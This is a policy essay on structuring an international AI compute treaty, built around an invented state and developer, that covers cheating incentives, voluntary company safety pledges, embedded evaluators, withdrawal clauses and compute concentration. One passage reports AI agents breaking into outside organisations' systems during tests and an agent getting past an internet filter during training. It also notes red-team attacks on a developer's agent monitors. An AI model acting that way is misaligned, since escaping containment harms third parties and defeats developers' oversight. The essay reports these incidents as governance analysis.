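Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a participant loses 4 by following the rules, gains 6 by breaking them and loses 1 by hiding the breach. A participant that cheats has a 0.6 chance of losing its benefits, and an honest one has a 0.05 chance. All these numbers are invented.

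| Value of the benefits | Following the rules | Breaking them | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 9 | Break them |
| 20 | 15 | 13 | Follow them |

The switch comes at about 16.4. When the benefits are worth 10, Norland would rather take part honestly than stay out, but it would do better by taking part and cheating. Its decision to sign up therefore gives the members little evidence about whether it will keep its word.

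Raising the benefits makes both joining and complying more attractive, which a higher fine can't do. Better inspections also help. If the chance of catching and excluding a cheat rose from 0.6 to 0.8, benefits of just over 12 would be enough. If inspectors made more mistakes and an honest participant's risk of exclusion rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the benefits would have to exceed 20.

Only benefits that the members can take back count towards the threshold. Suppose the benefits are worth 20, but half of that value is in chips already delivered. Following the rules is then worth 15.5 to Norland and breaking them is worth 19, so Norland cheats. The members would do better to supply things Norland keeps needing, such as maintenance, software updates or a yearly quota of new chips.

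The gain from a forbidden run could also be far larger than 6. If it were 60, the benefits would have to be worth about 115. A package generous enough to secure honest weekly reports may therefore be far too small to protect a cap.

The value of the outside option is probably too low as well, because if Norland stayed out, it could do openly whatever a cheat does in secret. If that were worth 6, Norland would prefer honest participation to staying out only if the benefits were above about 10.5. The threshold for honesty would still be 16.4, because it depends only on how following compares with cheating.

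The calculation treats Norland and Tarn as one decision-maker who chooses once, although a participant that expects to deal with the members for decades has more to lose. It ignores pride, fear of an arms race and changes of government. It also assumes that the benefits don't depend on who else takes part, but a shared register becomes more valuable as it covers more chips. The chance of losing benefits depends on the members' willingness to act as well as on detection. The United States repeatedly waived its sanctions on China over missile exports, and members that needed Norland's data might be equally reluctant to exclude it.

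### What members gain by admitting Norland

The strongest reason to admit Norland is that it would supply information about its chips and training runs. This information can also make cheating less attractive. If Norland's reports help raise the chance of catching a breach from 0.6 to 0.8, the members can offer it smaller benefits and still keep it honest.

Habit may also help. The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticised attribute most treaty breaches to unclear rules, weak administration and unexpected social or economic changes. They recommend technical help, better dispute settlement and more openness. On this view, officials in Norland who file weekly statements would learn how to count compute and whom to call about a discrepancy. Downs and colleagues reply that deliberate breaches are common where governments have something to gain. Many countries broke reasonably clear world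 trade rules because domestic industries wanted protection. Habit is therefore more likely to prevent late or muddled reports than a decision to conceal a valuable training run.

Unbound participants may also become members. In *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a small coalition can grow large if its members cooperate only partly with one another. The model concerns signatories, but the same reasoning might apply to a state that begins with light duties and takes on more as the agreement becomes more useful.

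### What could go wrong

Norland might take the benefits without changing its behavior. The members can limit this by tying each benefit to a specific action. For example, they could share the results of safety tests only with participants that submit their own models for testing, and stop sharing with any participant that stops submitting them.

Bound members might also choose to become unbound participants, as has happened in climate policy. New Zealand had a binding emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol for 2008 to 2012, but made a voluntary pledge for the years to 2020 while remaining a party to the protocol. Japan and Russia also remained parties without accepting a second binding target.

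In the participation example, the members may have little room in setting participants' benefits. Suppose full membership is worth 14 to a state after subtracting the burden of obeying the cap. A participant's benefits must be worth more than 16.4, or participants will cheat, but less than about 18.9, or members will want to step down. If membership were worth less than about 11.5, no level of benefits would meet both conditions. The members could widen the range by reserving some benefits, such as votes and priority for new chips, for full members. They could also close the participant tier to any state that has withdrawn from membership, which would protect the cap without making Norland's terms worse.

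False reassurance is harder to prevent. A minister who hears that eleven states "take part" and that inspectors visit the largest data centres may think the danger is under control, although the cap covers only 30 percent of the capacity. If Norland is cheating, the members could be worse off than if it had stayed out and they had prepared for the worst. The members can reduce the risk of false reassurance by publishing separate coverage figures for reporting and for the cap. AI companies have broken some of their voluntary promises, so the members would need to check what Norland and Tarn report.

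McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, object to binding limits altogether. They argue that agreements will never bind illiberal states, which will use any American restraint to catch up and the negotiations to weaken international norms. A tiered agreement could produce the imbalance they fear if democratic states accepted the cap and their rivals took part without accepting it. But McBride and Thierer consider dialogue on AI safety wise, and their objection applies much less to an exchange of information than to a cap. If they are right about rival states, the cap should take effect only once states with enough of the world's compute have accepted it, but members could start exchanging information immediately.

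Norland's participation would therefore probably strengthen the reporting system, even if the benefits were modest, as long as members could check much of what it reported. But its participation could weaken the cap if it led members to leave the agreement or stop preparing for a breach.

### Do soft commitments lead to binding ones?

Studies of trade suggest that formal membership isn't always essential. Andrew Rose reported in 2004 that members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization, did not trade noticeably more than outsiders. Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz re-examined the question in 2007, using data on trade between pairs of countries since the Second World War. Many of the supposed outsiders were colonies, newly independent states or provisional members that had rights and obligations under the agreement though they had not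 formally joined. When the researchers counted these as participants, they found that the agreement had substantially increased trade for both formal members and other participants. Many former colonies later became full members through an easy procedure. However, because these participants had real obligations, their record is better evidence about partial membership than about purely voluntary promises.

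In 2006, Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad looked more directly at how soft and hard law work together, comparing efforts to protect the north-east Atlantic, reduce air pollution in Europe and curb fishing subsidies. In 1987, for example, ministers from the North Sea states declared that they would cut certain pollutants by about half by 1995. The declaration had no legal force, which made it easier to agree on an ambitious goal quickly. Binding rules, including European Union law, then helped to carry it out. But the North Sea states were close neighbours with existing treaties and joint institutions, so this sequence may be harder to repeat between rivals.

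Some voluntary agreements have led to binding treaties, but others have not. In 1989 two UN bodies started a voluntary procedure that let countries refuse imports of listed hazardous chemicals and pesticides. Governments turned it into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, adopted in 1998 and in force since 2004. Governments also adopted non-binding principles on forests in 1992 and another non-binding text in 2007, but there is still no global forest treaty.

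Governments that are already willing to be bound may begin with a voluntary text because it is quicker. In that case, the treaty would have followed anyway, so successes like the Rotterdam Convention are weak evidence that soft law leads to hard law. A better test would compare similar states that did and did not make the voluntary promise, but such states are hard to find because governments choose whether to make it.

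Some outside participants become members much sooner than others. India became a partner in the missile regime eleven years after it promised to adhere, while Israel pledged adherence in 1991 and still isn't a partner. France told the United Nations in 1968 that it would behave like the states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but didn't join until 1992. By then the Cold War had ended and inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, so the earlier promise may have had little to do with the decision. If Norland took as long as France, improvements in algorithms could make the original compute cap obsolete before Norland joined.

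## What makes a voluntary promise hold, and how can it become binding?

Norland might take years to accept a legal duty, if it ever does. Until then, the members would depend on promises from Norland and Tarn. AI companies have made public promises to governments since 2023, so there is some record of how well such promises hold.

### How AI companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies on matters such as testing, security and watermarks. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024.

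The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17 percent there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public proof, and a company has good reasons not to publish details of its security. Some low-scoring companies also develop few models of their own. The study also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway.

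The July 2023 version also had a loophole. It covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a developer slightly behind the leaders could have argued that the commitments did not apply to it. The September version instead used the company's own best model as the threshold.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise. Four more companies signed later, and according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had still not published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, named six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI,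 and noted that IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind.

Publishing a framework commits a company to little if the framework leaves every important decision open. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. They acknowledge that this standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. Many companies write in their frameworks that they "may consider" a step such as a pause, without specifying who decides, so outsiders can't tell whether they have kept their word.

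The most recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no full framework two years after promising one. The grades cover much more than whether companies kept their promises, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The index is more useful here for its finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

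### Anthropic drops a pledge, and two companies pause

In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy since September 2023, four of them from February to May 2026.

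Anthropic's rewrite of its policy shows that other companies and governments could not have relied on the pledge when making their own plans, because Anthropic could change it alone and competition gave it a reason to. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), so the rewrite wasn't clearly a breach. It also doesn't prove that Anthropic had trained a model that the old policy would have forbidden.

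A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Its largest planned such run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, and on 31 August the company described a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments.

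On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses, which no treaty required, show that a leading developer will stop valuable work when its own systems have escaped its control. But the companies had just suffered embarrassing incidents while US regulators were investigating the industry, and each company chose what to stop and when to start again. A pause of a few weeks to repair safeguards is weak evidence that Tarn would stay below a cap for years while its rivals caught up. It is better evidence that Tarn would keep a narrower promise to stop a run after certain kinds of incident and to explain to the members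 why it has resumed.

### Declarations that others can check

Companies already report on their own promises. OpenAI (2025) published an update on its voluntary commitments before the Paris summit, and it also files reports under the Hiroshima process. OpenAI says in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, examined GPT-4o before its release. The figures are precise, but without a promised number of testers, readers can't tell from them whether OpenAI did enough.

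Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify in advance what evidence would show that a company has kept it. Tarn could promise to declare the site, start date and expected FLOP of every run above 10²⁶ at least 30 days before it begins. An employee or an electricity bill could later show that a declaration was false, and a false statement is harder to excuse than silence.

Stelling and colleagues also complain that companies revise their frameworks without listing or justifying the changes. Norland's letter could require that any changes be listed and justified, and that any weaker version wait 90 days before taking effect. If Norland decided to copy Anthropic's rewrite, the members would have those 90 days to respond before the old promise lapsed.

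### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually worked with limited access, information and time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

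The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control the reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

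Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against this kind of commercial tie.

METR's appointment in October answered part of that objection. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it free access to their models. It had also criticised Anthropic in public. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. In March a METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents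 and had found several new vulnerabilities, METR reports.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Its terms differ considerably from Anthropic's. The table draws on Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) for Anthropic and on thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* for OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
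|---|---|---|
| Access | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and staff, agreed for each assessment |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Mainly alignment, meaning whether models behave as intended, and safeguards |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report, but can remove information in narrow categories | Varies; Apollo publishes two reports, while Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |
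| Disputed removals | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

The blog post welcomes the OpenAI agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's team stays for four months and Transluce's for six weeks, and the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages. Neither team is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which may well be true, since the accord is less demanding than Altman's pledge.

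An embedded evaluator at Tarn could be useful for a compute agreement, depending on the exceptions. Anthropic's exceptions include details of model architecture. Infobae describes them as information that employees may not share, whereas UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes them as information that Anthropic can have removed from reports. The difference matters because a common estimate of a run's FLOP is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the amount of training data. An evaluator who couldn't learn the number of values would need to estimate FLOP from chip-hours instead.

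Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. But a bank can't send its examiners away, and they report to an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can publish what it finds, but it has no power to stop a run. The members would therefore need an agreed way to send urgent warnings, since a report published three months later would come too late for a run that takes 29 days.

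### Benefits that end unless someone renews them

Members that need Norland's data may hesitate to withdraw its benefits after a breach. They could avoid that decision by making each benefit expire unless they renew it.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a strong version of this device. The deal consisted of political commitments, but a UN Security Council resolution lifted sanctions on Iran in return. If a participating state reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one of them could restore the sanctions alone. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed that the move was valid.

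The threat did not keep Iran within the deal's limits. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which took away much of what Iran had gained, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The members would face the same problem if one of them cut off Norland's benefits for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute, because Norland would then have less to lose by concealing a run.

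The members could approve replacement chips for three months at a time. Supplies would stop automatically unless inspectors confirmed that Norland's reports were complete. Members would have to vote openly to excuse a breach.

### When the home state enforces a promise

A company's home state can turn its voluntary promise into a legal duty without negotiating with anyone. California has partly done this with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. What counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

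The maximum fine would be small for Tarn, whose 100,000 chips cost $1 million every five hours at $2 an hour each. A penalty for breaking a framework also gives a company a reason to write a vaguer one. Norland could avoid both problems by prescribing the important clauses itself, including the FLOP threshold at which Tarn has to declare a run, and by setting fines in proportion to the cost of the run.

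Consumer law can also make a voluntary promise binding, because the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public promise as deception of consumers. In 2012 Facebook accepted a binding order after the commission accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A similar case against Tarn would be harder, because it made its promise on training runs to ten governments, and its customers may never have relied on that promise.

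### From participant to member

Norland's letter could expire after two years. Norland would then have to choose between joining, making a new promise and giving up its benefits. A fixed date forces a decision only if missing it has consequences. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, states were due to submit new emission plans in February 2025. By September, only 57 of 194 had done so, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

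Another option is a duty that begins when others accept it. For example, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all expressed support for a possible pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together under identical and verifiable terms. None has settled what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge.

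A conditional promise is easy to avoid if the condition is vague. The European Union once offered to raise its target for cutting emissions by 2020 from 20 to 30 percent if other developed countries made "comparable" efforts. It never raised the target. Norland could set a more exact condition by promising to accept the cap on the day that every state on a named list has accepted it, as confirmed by the official who keeps the treaty's records. If another large holder of chips made the same promise, both duties would have to start on the same day. Otherwise, each could wait for the other to go first.

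Norland could also sign the treaty and apply its reporting rules provisionally while its parliament debated ratification. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits this, but provisional duties can be legally binding. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, but in 2014 arbitrators ordered it to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos because it had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally. A state that wants only a political commitment would have to expressly exclude provisional application.

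### Thresholds based on shares

The members also have to decide when the treaty takes effect. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, whereas climate treaties have required ratification by states that together produce a set share of emissions.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed ratification by 55 parties. These had to include industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced 36.1 percent and Russia 17.4 percent. Once the United States refused in 2001, the remaining countries could reach at most:

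100 − 36.1 = 63.9 percent with Russia

63.9 − 17.4 = 46.5 percent without Russia

The Kyoto Protocol's threshold for entry into force had given Russia a veto, although no rule named Russia. The European Union agreed in May 2004 to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

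The Paris Agreement could enter into force only after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. The United States and China, which together accounted for about 38 percent, joined on the same day in September 2016. The agreement took effect that November, less than eleven months after its adoption. It was also much easier to accept because each state sets its own target.

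A double threshold prevents a few large states from starting the agreement alone, and prevents many small ones from starting it without enough of the activity it covers. Suppose the compute treaty could take effect only after at least six states had joined and together held at least 55 percent of the world's compute in large data centres. Norland has 70 percent but is only one state, and the ten members are numerous enough but have too little compute, so neither could start the treaty without the other.

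The members could also set a different threshold for each duty. The reporting rules might take effect at 25 percent, which the ten could reach together if they hold nearly all of the remaining 30 percent. The cap might take effect only at 80 percent, so that members wouldn't restrain their own developers while Norland's remained unrestricted. But the cap would then restrain nobody until Norland joined.

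Shares of compute are harder to use than shares of emissions for deciding when a treaty takes effect. Kyoto's negotiators relied on a fixed table of past emissions, whereas new data centres can change a state's share of compute within a year, and outsiders can't locate most of the world's chips. A compute treaty could attach a table of shares on a fixed date and require states to update it every year until the treaty took effect. The updates would give states that wanted to delay the cap a reason to dispute the figures.

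### How long should leaving take?

Finke argues that governments will hesitate to limit AI unless they can see how the limit might end. His paper, presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, considers an agreement to cap training compute that China and the NATO states sign but some less capable states do not.

He looks for a condition under which governments should raise the cap. In order of importance, it should reflect the real level of risk, let states keep enough control over their own policy, be easy to verify and have worked before. No condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify but isn't tied to the level of risk, and developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend its last months preparing for larger training runs. Progress in safety research would be a better guide, but experts don't agree on how much is enough.

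Finke therefore recommends an agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties can't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also leave earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

He compares the exit clauses of eight treaty regimes and finds that none specifies when its purpose has been achieved. Most deal only with states that want to leave early:

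| Treaty | Notice | Must the state give a reason? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | No | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Yes, extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many states don't recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Yes | The United States left in 2002 |
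| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Yes | No withdrawals |
| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol (1985 and 1987) | One year, after four years | No | No withdrawals |
| START (1991) | Six months | Yes | Later treaties replaced it; Russia suspended its part in the last one, New START, in 2023 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after three years | No | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
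| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months | Yes | No withdrawals |

Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X says three.

He bases the four-month notice period on how quickly a data centre can be built. He imagines an outsider that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such project took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began could be free to train by the time it ended. He would prefer no withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up this way.

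That calculation doesn't apply to Norland, whose data centres already exist. Suppose Norland withdraws its promise on 1 March and the members give notice the same day. The members remain bound by the cap until 1 July. Tarn could finish four consecutive runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, at 29 days each, before the members could legally start their first. A participant that can leave overnight therefore has an advantage over every member, even if it never withdraws.

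General treaty law would help the members very little. A material breach by one party can allow the others to suspend a treaty, but Norland isn't a party and has broken no treaty duty. The Vienna Convention also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members, but the members knew about Norland's data centres when they signed.

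Shorter notice for members would reduce Norland's advantage, but it would also make it easier for a member to escape the cap. A narrower clause could let the members vote within a week to suspend only the cap if a participant with a large share of compute stopped reporting. The treaty's inspections and reporting rules would continue, and the cap would return once the participant resumed its reports. Norland could still provoke a suspension by stopping its reports, and members tired of the cap might welcome that.

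The members could also ask Norland to say in its letter that it intends to give four months' notice before ending its participation. Many non-binding memoranda include a similar statement. For more certainty, Norland could agree in writing to make only this clause legally binding. The clause would need to keep Norland's reports and inspections going until the notice expired, because the members could not learn from a warning alone what Tarn was training during those four months.

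## What changes when one developer holds most of the capability?

Tarn is larger than any real developer. At the end of 2025, no AI company used more than about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. The United States, with perhaps three-quarters of the total, is a much closer match for Norland. Before applying the invented case to real negotiations, governments would need to know who is ahead, by how much, and whether the lead is in model quality, one dangerous skill, chips or chipmaking.

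### How large is the lead?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lead of two points is worth:

2 ÷ 14 × 52 weeks = about 7 weeks

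GPT-4 held first place for about a year. Since February 2024, the leader has changed 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

A second index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, shows similar turnover. Google took first place on 28 October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Claude Fable 5.2 then passed it with 65 points, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had also overtaken Google, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

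The ranking of models also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but calls it bad at software engineering. A high rank doesn't mean that a model can replace a skilled worker. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

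Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, so the lag depends on how one measures it. By either measure, an agreement that delayed only the leading developer would give its members months rather than years before others released something similar.

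A lead in one field can be larger or more dangerous than a general lead. Lee finds that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored three points below Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and PYMNTS reports that the company offers it only to approved security customers. A training-compute threshold may not cover such a model, because a developer can specialise an existing model with far less compute than the original training took. Members worried about a particular skill would need tests for that skill as well as a compute threshold.

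### Who holds the compute?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) claims that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. These figures come from a dataset of AI supercomputers that, by Epoch AI's own estimate, covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity in March 2025. The dataset also records where the machines are, and their users may be in other countries.

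Measuring by ownership gives a similar share for the United States but a different one for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owns about 25 percent. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad. The 75 percent figure for the United States is therefore plausible, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty clause that depended on a few percentage points.

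OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google rents out much of what it owns. The table uses median estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in units equal to one Nvidia H100. The shares assume that chips equal to 16 million H100s were operating worldwide. The last column shows how long each developer would take to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP if it used every chip at the speed assumed for Tarn.

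| Developer | H100 equivalents | Likely range | Share of world compute | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 40 hours |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 44 hours |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 58 hours |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 70 hours |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 113 hours |

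No developer in the table comes near 40 percent, the share that Tarn will have in the calculations below. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may be in the wrong order, since their ranges overlap. Even the smallest of the five could complete a forbidden run within a week, so a low share of the world's compute is no reason to leave a developer out of a cap.

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. US merger guidelines treat markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The five developers contribute only about 325 points. The same calculation for the three national shares gives 75² + 15² + 5² = 5,875. By this measure, a negotiator faces a fairly unconcentrated group of companies and one dominant home state.

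The leading developers' shares of the world's AI compute could grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates this with a scenario in which the top two developers together start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They reach 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. At that pace, a single developer with 12 percent would pass 40 percent in a little over four years. Epoch stresses that this growth may not continue, because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

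A lead in making chips gives a company a different kind of power from a lead in AI capability. Nvidia's chips account for most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so Nvidia matters more to an export rule than to a cap on training. But Google's own chips provide almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100 equivalents. If members persuaded Nvidia to stop supplying a developer like Google, most of that developer's existing capacity would still come from non-Nvidia chips, though it would depend on outside factories and memory suppliers.

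### What does the leader add to coverage?

In this invented case, the ten members hold 25 percent of the world's compute. Tarn holds 40 percent, other companies in Norland hold 30 percent, and the rest of the world holds the remaining 5 percent.

If Tarn joins as a participant and declares all its chips, declared compute rises from 25 to 65 percent. Bound compute, the share under a legal limit, stays at 25 percent. If inspectors have so far confirmed three-quarters of Tarn's declaration, the members can vouch for 55 percent. Governments that announced "65 percent coverage" would be counting all declared compute, whether or not it was confirmed or legally limited.

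| Situation | Bound compute | Declared compute | Neither bound nor declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland becomes a member | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Only Tarn takes part | 25% | 65% | 35% |
| Neither takes part | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Tarn takes part, but an outside rival overtakes it | 25% | 45% | 55% |

In the last row, the rival has grown to 40 percent and Tarn has shrunk to 20. Declared coverage has fallen by 20 points although Tarn has kept its promise.

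A cap that binds only the members also changes who can train the largest models. Tarn, the non-member developer that the members worry about most, starts with 40 percent of the compute available for runs above the limit. The cap removes the members' 25 percent from that total, which raises Tarn's share to 40 of the remaining 75 points, or 53 percent.

Tarn's declarations would greatly improve the members' picture of the world's compute, but the missing 35 percent could still hide many forbidden runs.

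### An offer from the leader: the Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a control plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the control system was working.

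Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, then deal with controls. Each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not succeed without Soviet agreement. By the time the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, the United States had gone from about nine bombs to well over a hundred.

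Even if the United States had given up all its bombs under the Baruch Plan, its scientists would still have known how to build them. A developer that deleted its best model would keep a similar advantage, because its staff would still have their experience. The plan might have failed even with better sequencing. Stalin had already started an urgent weapons programme, Soviet spies were supplying it with American designs, and he might have refused any plan that required inspections.

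For compute, small simultaneous steps would avoid part of this problem. Norland could open one of Tarn's sites on the same day the members opened a comparable site, and both could then move on to the next pair. Neither would have to rely on the other's promise to disarm later.

### A majority that shrank: Intelsat

The United States also led in communications satellites when Western governments founded Intelsat in 1964. Comsat, a private company created by Congress, represented the United States. It held an initial share of 61 percent and managed the satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and the temporary agreement guaranteed that Comsat's share would never fall below half.

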